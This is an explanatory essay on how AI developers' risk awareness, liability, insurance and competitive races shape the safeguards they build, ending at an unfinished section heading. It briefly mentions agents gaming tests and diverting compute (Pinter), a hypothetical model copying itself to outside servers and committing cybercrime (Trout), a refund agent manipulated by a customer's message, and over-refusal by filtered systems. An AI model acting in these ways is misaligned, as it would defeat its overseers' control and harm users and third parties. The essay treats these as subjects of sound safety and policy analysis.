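# How developers' risk awareness and commercial pressure shape the safeguards built into AI systems

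## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI developers use safeguards to prevent or limit harm. Some safeguards are part of the system itself, such as training that makes a model refuse certain requests, or a filter on its answers. Others are part of the process around it, such as tests before release, rules about who gets access, or a requirement that a person approve an action. A few frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models and decide which safeguards those models have. Many more product teams build applications, usually on a model that somebody else trained, and add their own safeguards.

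People commonly expect any AI developer that understands a risk to build more and stronger safeguards against it. They also expect commercial pressure to reduce the safeguards developers actually build. Commercial pressure here means any push from revenue, investors, rivals or launch dates that gives a developer more to lose by building a safeguard. Some early plain statements of these expectations are narrower than the version people tend to repeat.

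### Where the claim comes from

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Kaj Sotala (2016) asked why a research group might release a powerful AI system that it could keep confined. One reason he gave was misplaced confidence, since a team must first "take seriously the possibility of it being dangerous" before it will confine an AI. He hoped that researchers would adopt safeguards once they thought their systems were becoming more generally capable, but he said this would depend on the safety culture of the field and of the particular group. In his 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), he explicitly linked risk awareness to safeguards, writing that a group that wrongly concludes its AI cannot reach a dangerous level may apply too few of them.

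Another reason Sotala gave was commercial competition. A business whose rivals let AI systems run their operations will probably lose to them unless it does the same, so each has an incentive to loosen control. He also saw a restraint on this, because a malfunction can ruin the company that handed over control. He expected this danger to restrain large established firms more than start-ups, and cited the trading company Knight Capital, which lost $440 million to a software glitch in 2012, as a sign of how much risk some businesses will accept. All of this is argument and analogy about systems that did not exist when he wrote.

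In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then researchers at OpenAI, put the claim in economic terms. They argued that speed is worth more to a company when others are racing it, so companies in a race can be expected to spend less on safety than they would alone. The argument requires that coming first bring at least a moderate advantage, which they admit may not hold in AI, and that money spent on safety speed up development less than the same money spent elsewhere. They called the paper an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios" and made no prediction. Their only comment on risk awareness was that companies over-confident in the safety of their systems may invest too little in reducing risk.

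Sotala agrees with Askell and colleagues that a developer who fails to see a danger will guard against it too little. Neither claims that a developer who does see it will guard against it enough, and the argument about racing implies that many will not. The more hopeful view that knowledge brings action is common among developers. In *We are not Future-ready* (2025), an interview study of AI developers in Europe, ten of 25 participants brought up education and awareness as a way to improve privacy, and many thought that better-informed action could follow once the risks were clear. This view treats awareness as sufficient for action, but evidence for the earlier claim that awareness is necessary does not show that it is sufficient.

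### Safeguards in a refund agent

An online shop's product team might build a customer-service agent, a language model that uses the shop's order records and payment system to answer questions and issue refunds on its own. The agent could misread a record, or be persuaded by a customer's message, and refund a purchase that never happened. It could tell one customer another's address. A fault could make it pay the same refund forty times. The team can act against these harms at every stage of the work, but each safeguard uses resources the shop would like to spend elsewhere.

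| Stage | Example of a safeguard | What it mainly costs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Remove card numbers and addresses from the old support chats that the agent learns from | Staff time |
| Training | Train the model to decline refunds for orders it cannot find | Computing budget, specialist staff |
| Testing | Have employees play dishonest customers and count the wrongful refunds | Weeks before the launch date |
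| Release | Cap automatic refunds at $50, send larger ones to a person, start with 1% of customers | Slower service, wages, later revenue |
| Monitoring | Log every refund, raise an alarm when the daily total jumps, keep a switch that turns refunds off | Permanent staffing, computing for each conversation |

The shop is invented, but the measures are common. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) lists human oversight, limits on actions, access control, validation and data cleaning among the controls that developers at IBM put on their agents. Askell and colleagues add two measures that are not visible in the software, which are postponing a release until the evidence of safety is good enough and abandoning a project if it never is.

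Some of these measures address the cause of a harm, and others limit its consequences. Checking that the order exists prevents a wrongful refund, while the $50 cap limits the loss from one that still goes through. Lee and colleagues call the first kind preventive controls and the second protective controls. A careful team wants both because it will not think of every cause.

A product team has little control over the safeguards added in training. If it rents its model from a frontier company, that company has already decided which requests the model refuses, and the product inherits those refusals whether or not anyone on the team has thought about the risk. Crediting all of a product's safeguards to the team's understanding of risk therefore overstates that understanding.

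### Why counting is not enough

Robustness is how reliably a safeguard works under conditions its builders did not choose, including deliberate attempts to defeat it. Robustness and the number of safeguards can change independently.

Suppose the team protects the agent against invented purchases with four safeguards: an instruction in the model's prompt, training the model to refuse, a second model that reviews each decision, and a third that screens customers' messages. Each misses one fraudulent request in ten. If the misses were independent, all four would miss the same request only once in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But all four work by interpreting much the same text, so a message that gets past one may well get past the others. If their misses coincide completely, the four together let through one fraudulent request in ten, the same as any one alone.

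The first shop has four safeguards, but a different shop has only one. Its payment software rejects any refund that does not match a paid order, regardless of the model's output. This shop is much safer than the first against invented purchases, but it has no protection against a customer with a real order who lies about the parcel never arriving. The number of safeguards therefore still matters when each one covers a different route to harm.

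Anyone with access to the product or its documents can count its safeguards, but measuring their robustness takes trials, and the developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed lacked reliable methods for judging whether their controls worked. This difference matters particularly for the commercial half of the claim, because pressure can weaken a safeguard without changing the count. If the shop brings its launch forward and cuts testing from two weeks to two days, the checklist still has a tick beside "tested".

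### Awareness, motivation and ability

Several obstacles can keep people who know about a harm from putting a working safeguard in place. Researchers have sorted these obstacles using a scheme borrowed from computer security. *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* (Das, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) seeks to explain why ordinary users ignore expert advice. In early 2018, for instance, fewer than 10% of Google account holders had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. The paper identifies three barriers from a review of earlier research: people may not know about the threat or the remedy (awareness), may not want to act (motivation), or may be unable to carry out what they intend (ability). Das and colleagues treat awareness, motivation and ability as all necessary and as affecting one another. They write that "Awareness,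 alone, does not result in action".

They also explain why it is unusually hard to persuade people to adopt protective behaviour. It is preventive, so the reward is that something bad doesn't happen. It is secondary to whatever the person sat down to do. It is also abstract, since few people have a feel for how a software update makes them safer. These reasons fit the refund team fairly well. The team's job is to ship an agent that answers customers, and nobody at the shop is responsible for preventing losses from fraud that hasn't happened yet.

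Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, extended the framework from users to the people who build AI products, and the IBM study did the same for agents. Das and colleagues count knowledge of remedies as part of awareness. To test the claim about developers, it is better to define risk awareness narrowly, as knowing that a specific harm can arise from the system one is building, and to treat knowledge of remedies as part of ability. Otherwise "aware developers build more safeguards" comes close to saying that people who know how to build safeguards build them. The two kinds of knowledge can also diverge in practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on the industry's fairness, privacy and safety work, reports that practitioners' growing awareness does not necessarily become deep or usable knowledge.

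The other adjustment concerns who is harmed. A user who skips two-factor authentication mostly endangers their own account. The shop pays for a wrongful refund, but when the agent gives out a customer's address, the customer bears most of the harm. Economists call it an externality when a decision harms people who did not make it. A team can therefore understand both risks equally well but be much more motivated to prevent wrongful refunds.

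In practice the barriers overlap. Practitioners in *Privy* (2025), a study of a tool for spotting privacy risks in AI product ideas, described third-party components whose data flows they could not see, which is a problem of awareness. One of them said that when outside teams fail to report a privacy issue, "then we're not responsible for it", which gives practitioners a reason not to find out.

The framework is a way of sorting obstacles, and its claim that all three conditions are necessary looks too strong for developers. Das and colleagues cite a survey of more than 800 people in the United States and India in which those least inclined to act on security had mostly acted because a mandatory update or an employer's policy forced them to. A product team can likewise add a refund cap because its payment provider requires one.

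### Where commercial pressure enters

Commercial pressure is partly a matter of motivation, because a later launch, a larger wage bill and a worse product all make a safeguard less attractive. Askell and colleagues list much the same drawbacks: time, money, lost performance, and products a company decides not to build. Their example of lost performance is a speed limit on self-driving cars. The blog Cold Takes describes a hypothetical customer service system that refuses valid questions after its developers stop it from giving false or harmful answers. The refund agent has the same problem, since a model strict enough to turn away every fraudster will also turn away some honest customers, who will complain to the shop.

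But the same pressures also reduce ability. A team with no security specialist cannot design a good attack test, even if it wants one, and a team that has spent its computing budget cannot run a second model over every conversation. These pressures can also reduce awareness. Testing is a safeguard, but it also teaches a team what can go wrong, so a deadline that removes the test removes the knowledge that would have prompted further safeguards. This makes the effects of awareness and pressure hard to separate. If well-protected products turn out to come from well-informed developers, part of the reason may be that the developers learned about the risks while putting safeguards in place.

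### What would count as evidence

The most useful test of the awareness half compares developers who face the same pressure and have the same skills but differ in what they know. An experimenter could tell half the teams in a study about the lying customer, then compare what each team builds and how well it works. Dated documents can provide similar evidence about real products if they show that developers knew of a harm before they built the safeguard. If a developer demonstrably knew of a serious harm and released the system without an available safeguard, that counts against the claim that awareness is enough, but one such case counts only slightly against the weaker claim that awareness helps on average.

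Testing the commercial half of the claim requires cases where pressure varies. Teams that cut or shorten safeguards when a deadline tightens or a rival launches, while their knowledge and staff stay the same, would support it. Companies that keep or add safeguards under heavier pressure, or delay a product even though the delay hurts them, would count against it. Simple comparisons between companies are weak evidence for either half, because a large company may have more safety staff, knowledge, rivals and money, and each could affect its safeguards. Commercial motives can also strengthen safeguards, since a shop that fears refund fraud has a selfish reason to prevent it.

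Missing safeguards are also hard to detect because they leave no code or log entries. The refund agent without a cap behaves exactly like the agent with one until somebody asks for $5,000. Even if an outsider notices the gap, the reason for it may be unclear. The team may never have thought of a cap, may have considered one and judged it too expensive, may have been unable to make it work with the payment system, or may have believed that another check already covered the case. Only a decision that the cap was too expensive would clearly support the part of the claim about commercial pressure.

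Companies have little reason to be open about their privacy practices. Lee, Gao and colleagues point out in their 2024 study that poor practice can bring a lot of bad press while good practice earns hardly any praise, so institutional practices "may be intentionally opaque". They recruited people who had taken part in privacy work, which left out teams that had never discussed privacy, and they acknowledge that this may have skewed their sample towards higher awareness.

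A missing safeguard becomes visible when there is some record of what the developer could have built, such as an internal proposal that a manager turned down or a rival's product that has the feature. Frontier companies also publish safety frameworks, in which they explain which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards each one triggers, so outsiders can compare a release with those commitments. Sometimes the evidence comes later, as when a team adds a refund cap the week after a large loss, which suggests that it could have built the cap sooner. Establishing whether anyone had asked for the cap sooner requires a document or a witness.

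## Economic theory of one developer's choice of safeguards

The online shop pays for wrongful refunds itself, so it can roughly estimate what a $50 cap would save. A frontier company deciding whether to spend another week making a model safer faces a similar calculation, except that other people may bear most of the loss if something goes wrong. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the standard economic model of accidents, which assumes that anyone who might cause an accident chooses the level of care that minimizes the cost of that care plus the loss they expect to pay.

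With a single safeguard, the answer is yes or no. A developer that has no rivals and cares only about money will install it if

s × Δp × L > c

L is the total loss the harm would cause to everyone. Δp is the developer's estimate of how much the safeguard lowers the probability of that harm, and s is the share of the loss that the developer will bear through damages, fines or lost customers. The cost of the safeguard, c, includes any revenue lost to delay. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but other motives rarely make companies less safe, so the assumption is close to a worst case.

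### A worked example

Suppose a harm would cost $1 billion and the developer expects to bear 30% of it. The developer believes the risk is 2% and that a safeguard would cut it to 0.5%, but adding the safeguard would delay release by a week, which would cost $6 million. The reduction in risk is worth only $4.5 million to the developer (0.3 × 0.015 × $1 billion), so it releases the model without the safeguard. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

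| What changes | Share borne (s) | Perceived risk, before and after | Benefit to the developer | Cost (c) | Does it install the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 2% to 0.5% | $4.5 million | $6 million | No |
| The developer learns that the risk is 4% | 0.3 | 4% to 1% | $9 million | $6 million | Yes |
| A week's delay now costs twice as much | 0.3 | 4% to 1% | $9 million | $12 million | No |
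| The developer must bear half the loss | 0.5 | 4% to 1% | $15 million | $12 million | Yes |

In this example, awareness adds the safeguard and commercial pressure removes it, as commonly expected. But the effect of awareness is multiplied by s, the share of the loss the developer bears. If that share were just 10%, eliminating the entire 4% risk would be worth $4 million to the developer, so even accurate information about the risk would not justify a $6 million delay. A developer that bore the entire loss would have installed the safeguard at the start, when it still thought the risk was 2%, because the benefit would have been $15 million.

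The example also assumes that the safeguard removes three quarters of the risk, however large the risk is. A developer might learn that the risk is 4% and also that its filter only lowers the risk to 3.5%. The benefit of the filter is then $1.5 million, less than before the developer learned either fact. A developer can also reduce its safeguards because it learns that it overestimated a danger.

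### Why the developer's share is below one

Some of the loss falls on people who neither built nor bought the system. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. The court is the customer, but bias in the software hurts the defendant. They also mention harms too diffuse to attribute to any one company, such as a gradual loss of trust in online sources, and harms to future generations, who cannot penalise the developer.

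When many companies jointly create a risk, even a well-informed one has little reason to reduce it. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, modelled firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. An agent may divert some of it to a task its owner doesn't want, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. A common loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity. Each firm is too small to change that probability, so its owner takes it as given. In terms of the inequality, Δp is roughly zero for each firm acting alone, but would be well above zero if they all acted together. The owners know what their agents want and foresee what they will do, but in the simplest version of the model they still invest too much in AI capacity. This result depends on the structure of the economy,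 and in a two-sector version Pinter found a case where firms invest too little in one sector.

The law can raise s by making developers pay damages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard principle from the economics of accidents, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. When several parties can reduce it, any party with nothing at stake will tend to do too little. Current rules follow this principle poorly. The provider of a defective model is hard to hold liable under product liability law, and contracts divide losses between the provider and the business using the model but don't cover injured outsiders. A human supervisor who approves an agent's last step may be liable even when the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

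Under a negligence rule, a developer pays damages only if it took too little care. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), some scholars call behaviour negligent when a foreseeable risk, measured as probability times loss, exceeds the expected benefit of taking it, though others dispute this definition. The formula, P × L > B, resembles the inequality above but has no s, so it counts the victims' losses in full. By that standard, the developer in the first row of the table looks negligent, because it saved $6 million by leaving $15 million of expected harm. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can also give a stronger incentive than strict liability, under which an injurer pays whether or not it was careful. This is because proper care removes liability altogether under negligence, rather than only making it less likely.

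Negligence liability depends on the harm being foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that AI agents can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict, which makes negligence hard to prove. Developers may also argue that a user who tricked the model into misbehaving broke the chain of causation. The paper would allow that defence only when the attack was sophisticated, so that a developer with weak safeguards could not rely on it. The foreseeability requirement may also discourage companies from recording risks, because an internal memo about a danger could help a victim prove that the developer foresaw it.

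### Losses larger than the company

A court cannot collect more than a company has, which Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on making it safe. Shavell's model implies that, under strict liability, injurers with assets below some level take no care, and that above that level care rises with assets.

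Suppose the developer in the worked example has $300 million in assets, exactly its 30% share of the $1 billion loss. If the harm grew to $10 billion, the developer would owe $3 billion but could still lose only $300 million. The safeguard would still be worth $9 million to the developer, while its value to everyone combined would rise from $30 million to $300 million. The developer's effective share, s, would fall from 0.3 to 0.03 with no change in the law.

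It is doubtful how well this describes frontier companies. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gave judgment-proofness as one of the main reasons to require them to insure against catastrophes. But after examining their finances in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concluded, to his surprise, that other problems matter more. He asked whether each company could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and clearly could. Many of the start-ups plausibly could not, though he thought Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money if their investors did not panic.

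These figures are from 2025, and the companies' finances change within months. The $20 billion threshold is based on insurers' capacity, not on how large an AI catastrophe could be. A loss a hundred times larger would exceed the net assets of any company on his list, so his argument that large companies are not judgment-proof holds only for smaller losses.

### Staying in business and judging rare events

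A bankrupt company loses its future profits as well as its current assets, but the basic judgment-proof model leaves out the future profits. On this point, Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. A firm may take more care than is best for society if accidents are the main threat to its survival, but it takes less care than the judgment-proof model alone would predict if the main threat is poor profits.

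Suppose a start-up is worth $2 billion to its owners, and a week's delay raises its chance of missing its next funding round and closing by half a percentage point. The delay costs the owners $10 million on top of any lost sales. If a safeguard that takes a week to add cuts the risk of a ruinous accident from 4% to 1%, it protects $60 million of the company's value and is worth the delay. If it cuts the risk from 0.4% to 0.1%, it protects only $6 million, and the owners are better off taking the chance. Trout thinks AI start-ups are mostly in this second position for catastrophes, because they lose money, depend on investors who expect rapid growth, and fear falling behind rivals more than they fear a rare accident.

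Δp in the inequality is a belief, and people judge rare events poorly. Trout reviews research showing that they may round a very small probability down to zero or greatly exaggerate it. Optimists can estimate the average risk correctly and still think their own is lower. People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and in 2025 Trout could find no major AI accident. A developer can therefore be aware of a harm and still act as if it will never happen.

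Most of these studies are about how people buy insurance, though Trout cites research that found the same biases in managers. He also notes that managers tend to hold a post for only a few years and are judged on quarterly results, which gives them little personal reason to prevent an accident that may be decades away. He extends this argument to AI founders by inference from research on entrepreneurs in general, who tend to be overconfident.

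### When safeguards are profitable

The inequality does not require s to be small. Askell and colleagues summarise the standard economic case that the market can make companies pay for unsafe products. If customers know how safe a product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it, and the developer loses money even if nobody sues. Suppose the whole $1 billion loss in the worked example would fall on the developer's customers, and they know that the safeguard cuts the risk from 4% to 1%. Together they should be willing to pay up to $30 million more for the safer model, which would justify even the $12 million delay.

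*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how such incentives could pass from one company to another. A provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in chatbots to answer customers. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers reputational damage or pays the penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can buy data for further safety training. Tsoy writes an agency's cost per unit of output as a + b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety data, b is the size of the accident costs that more data can reduce, and β is how quickly data reduce them. Each agency adds data until the next batch would cost more than it saves. If β is 1, quadrupling b doubles the total amount of data an agency wants.

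The provider in this model bears none of the accident costs directly, but it invests in safety because the agencies will pay higher fees for a safer AI model. Because it bargains with them over those fees, it collects only part of what its safety work is worth to them. It may therefore invest less than the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit, while competing agencies generally invest more than that amount. An agency that gets a safer AI model cuts back its own safety work, but never by enough to reduce total safety.

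So profit can lead both model providers and product teams to add safeguards. Tsoy gets this result by assuming that accidents cost the agencies money, which is uncertain for many harms. He also assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful, but the strict refund agent is less useful when it turns honest customers away. He leaves out catastrophic risks.

The assumption that accidents are costly seems reasonable for harms that customers can see. Trout gives the example of language models that state made-up facts, which makes businesses reluctant to rely on them for important work. A company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage, and he has no doubt that AI companies put considerable effort into it. Practitioners also cite customer demand as a motive for safety work. If harms are frequent, a developer can estimate Δp from its own records, and customers who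 can trace a fault to a product know whom to blame.

The same mechanism is much weaker when harms take years to appear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of checking an AI system's work as the checker's wage, times the delay before the result is known, divided by the checker's experience. A company checks the work only if that cost is within its budget, so the errors that take longest to appear are the most likely to go unchecked unless liability or insurance raises the budget. The mechanism is weaker still in Trout's example of a catastrophic accident, in which a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes. The victims never bought the product, so they have no purchases to withdraw.

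### What insurance can change

Insurance replaces a rare, large loss with a regular premium. Suppose the developer must insure its $300 million share of the loss, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. At a 4% yearly risk the premium is $12 million, and the safeguard lowers it to $3 million. The saving is the same $9 million as in the table, but now it appears in the accounts every year. Because the saving depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the developer's, even an overconfident founder would have a reason to install the safeguard.

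This works only if the insurer knows whether the safeguard is in place and working. If it can't tell, it charges $12 million either way and the developer saves nothing. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) concluded that compulsory cover tends to improve the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how much care a company takes, but weakens it when they cannot. This is a serious problem for AI because developers themselves lack reliable ways to judge whether their controls work.

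The companies that most need insurance have the least reason to buy it. In Shavell's 1986 example, seven tenths of the premium for full coverage would pay for the $70,000 that the injurer could not have paid. This weak incentive to buy insurance is the main argument for making it compulsory. Insurers can also cut their own losses without making anyone safer. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who helped clients keep damaging information hidden.

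Nuclear power provides some evidence for both sides. American operators' liability insurance did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Afterwards, the operators realised that one careless company could ruin the reputation of them all. They founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, that came to use the inspections when setting premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of industry self-regulation, though he adds that the threat of government action helped sustain it. He wants governments to require similar cover for AI catastrophes. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the study.

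When he wrote, several insurers were already selling cover for small and medium-sized AI accidents. Standard policies did not fully cover catastrophes, because they excluded war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and capped the payout on any single claim. Developers therefore could not lower their premiums by making such catastrophes less likely.

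## Models of rivalry between developers

In the worked example, a week's delay cost the developer a fixed sum. When rivals pursue the same prize, that cost depends on how fast they move, and they in turn react to the delay. Economists and AI researchers study this with race models, in which developers compete to finish first and can move faster by giving up safety.

### Two teams and one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race that much later work builds on. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance that this AI succeeds equals the winner's safety level. If it fails, there is a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster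 30% of the time.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

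In an example with two teams, the enmity is 1 and capabilities can be between 0 and 2. Team A has a capability of 1.4 and team B has 0.9. Their choices depend on what they know.

Suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Each expects to win half the time. Starting from full safety, a cut of 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by 0.005 (0.01/μ), and since winning is worth 1, its expected payoff rises by 0.005. But the cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005 and cancels the gain. At lower levels of safety a win is worth less, so further cuts would lose more than they gain, and both teams choose full safety. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

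If each team knows only its own capability, both set safety at half of it. If B follows this rule, its score is, from A's point of view, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If A has capability 1.4 and chooses safety q, it wins with probability 1.4 − q and succeeds with probability q. The product q(1.4 − q) is largest when q is 0.7, half of A's capability.

When both capabilities are public, B knows it will lose unless it takes more risk, and it has no reason to hold back because it values A's success no more than a disaster. B could score nearly 0.9 by dropping almost all its safety, so A cuts its own safety to 0.5 to keep its score at 0.9 and stay ahead. More generally, B can overtake A only if its safety is below A's by more than A's lead in capability. B gains nothing by doing this if A's safety minus the lead is no more than (1 − e) times A's safety, so the highest safety level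 at which A can stay ahead is its lead divided by e.

| What the teams know | A's safety in the example | Average risk, two teams | Average risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 0.7 | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

The averages come from the model's formulas and cover every capability the teams might have. Teams always take the least risk when they know nobody's capability, but knowing everyone's can lead to less risk than knowing only their own. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and μ is 0.4, so that skill matters little, two teams run a 73% risk when capabilities are public and an 82% risk when each knows only its own.

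### Knowing the rival and knowing the risk

This result comes from varying how much teams know about who is ahead. Every team in the model already knows exactly how likely its choices are to cause a disaster, so the result does not show that awareness of risk weakens safeguards.

A small change to the model shows the effect of underestimating the risk. Suppose that neither team knows its own or the other's capability, as in the first row of the table, but both believe the risk of disaster is half its true level. Cutting safety now seems half as dangerous, while winning still seems valuable. Both teams cut safety to zero, expecting a 50% chance of disaster when disaster is actually certain. With accurate beliefs, they would have chosen full safety.

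Accurate beliefs don't always protect the teams. If μ is 1 instead of 2, giving up safety has more effect on who wins, and two fully informed teams choose safety of 0.5, which means a 50% risk of disaster. In this model, awareness of the risk can be necessary for safety without being sufficient.

Reducing enmity helps in every version. If enmity in the example were 0.5, A could keep full safety even with both capabilities public, because B would rather let A succeed than take the risk needed to overtake. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that sharing the prize has the same effect. Suppose the winner must give half of the prize to good causes, and teams value a donated dollar at 80% of one they keep. Then B gets something from A's success, and with an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, A's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

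### When teams copy whoever is doing well

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory to model teams that imitate successful rivals. A team plays either SAFE or UNSAFE in each of many rounds of development. Playing SAFE takes more money and time. An UNSAFE team works v times as fast as a SAFE one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

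Average earnings per round are scaled here so that each of two competing SAFE teams earns 1. When the finish is close and the final prize outweighs any income along the way, a SAFE team facing an UNSAFE one earns almost nothing, because it loses the race. Its UNSAFE rival earns 2v(1 − p). When both teams are UNSAFE, each earns v(1 − p).

Suppose cutting corners (playing UNSAFE) makes a team 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60% chance of a setback. An UNSAFE team then earns 1.2 against a SAFE rival and 0.6 against an UNSAFE one. A team earns more by playing UNSAFE whatever its rival does, but if both play UNSAFE, each earns 0.6 instead of the 1 it would earn if both played SAFE.

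Unsafe play is collectively harmful when v(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently when p > 1 − 1/v. Safe play spreads through imitation only when its total payoff against the two kinds of rival exceeds that of unsafe play, which requires p > 1 − 1/(3v). At 1.5 times the speed, these thresholds for p are 33% and 78%. When p is below 33%, unsafe play spreads and benefits the teams. Between 33% and 78%, it spreads but harms them. Above 78%, the danger to each team is great enough that safe play takes over.

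When the finish is far away and teams depend mainly on what they earn in each round, detection matters more than speed, because a team caught cutting corners earns nothing that round. With the costs and earnings that Han and colleagues use, and a 50% chance of detection, safe play tends to win at every level of risk. When the chance of a setback is below one in three, however, the teams would earn more if they all played UNSAFE. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking sometimes needs encouragement.

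That conclusion depends on whose welfare they count. They define social welfare as the average benefit to the teams in the race, and even when they let a disaster spread, it spreads to other participants. Harm to outsiders could turn some of the unsafe play they call beneficial into a loss for everyone else.

### Three companies in a takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between three frontier companies. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research, and the rest for serving customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one winner gets half of the industry's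 value and the companies divide the other half equally. A company that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning.

In the model, danger grows with capability and the speed of progress, and falls with safety knowledge. This knowledge builds up over time, so slower progress usually lowers the total risk. When the three companies race, they spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. When a common rule sets the same research share for all three to maximise their joint profit, they finish in 69 months and the chance falls to 5.8%.

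The racing figures are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed the 50% research share, then adjusted the value of a head start until that share was each company's best choice. The model produces the common rule, under which companies put just 0.06% of their computing power into capability research. The only downside for them is delay, because Gan leaves out what they earn from customers along the way. When he capped the delay at 12 months, the best common rule still left a 47% risk.

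To explain the difference, Gan asks how much risk one month of delay must remove before companies will accept it. He measures risk as cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, delay costs the companies only a later payoff, so they accept a month if it lowers the total by 0.0025. A company acting alone wants a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much, for two reasons:

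- **The shared hazard.** If one company slows down, only its own third of the hazard falls. A month must therefore be three times as valuable to make up for the wait, which raises the requirement to 0.0075.
- **The contest.** A company that slows down alone is also less likely to win the prize. This adds another 0.075.

Gan then removed these forces separately. The 37 months in the table follow from his formula for arrival dates.

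| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race in which finishing early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the shared-hazard problem is removed first, that closes most of the gap, and removing the contest closes the remaining 39%. Because the two forces multiply each other, neither percentage alone measures the contest's importance. Gan's average of the contest's share over both orders is 65%. It falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

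One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three companies cuts its research to the 0.06% share, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule would bring. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in his model it doesn't slow the race. It could still reduce risk if the audits led to more safety work. When every company in the model gives 25% of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe in a race falls from 75% to 53.6%, even though the companies offset some of the added protection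 by going faster. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance would be 4.1%. Gan doesn't model the audits, so he doesn't estimate how well they would work.

The calibration fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, because no value of a head start then makes 50% research a company's best choice. When Gan instead kept the original value of a head start, companies facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff raced as fast as the model allowed. The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would then push companies past 50%, and no contest would be needed to explain the race. In surveys he cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%. He argues that the chance should be higher for a full-speed takeoff than in these general estimates, but they are uncomfortably close to the 11.8%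 threshold.

His case for delay also depends on safety knowledge growing over time. Without that growth, moving slowly just means living with dangerous systems for longer, and even companies under a common rule would not slow down.

### The number of rivals

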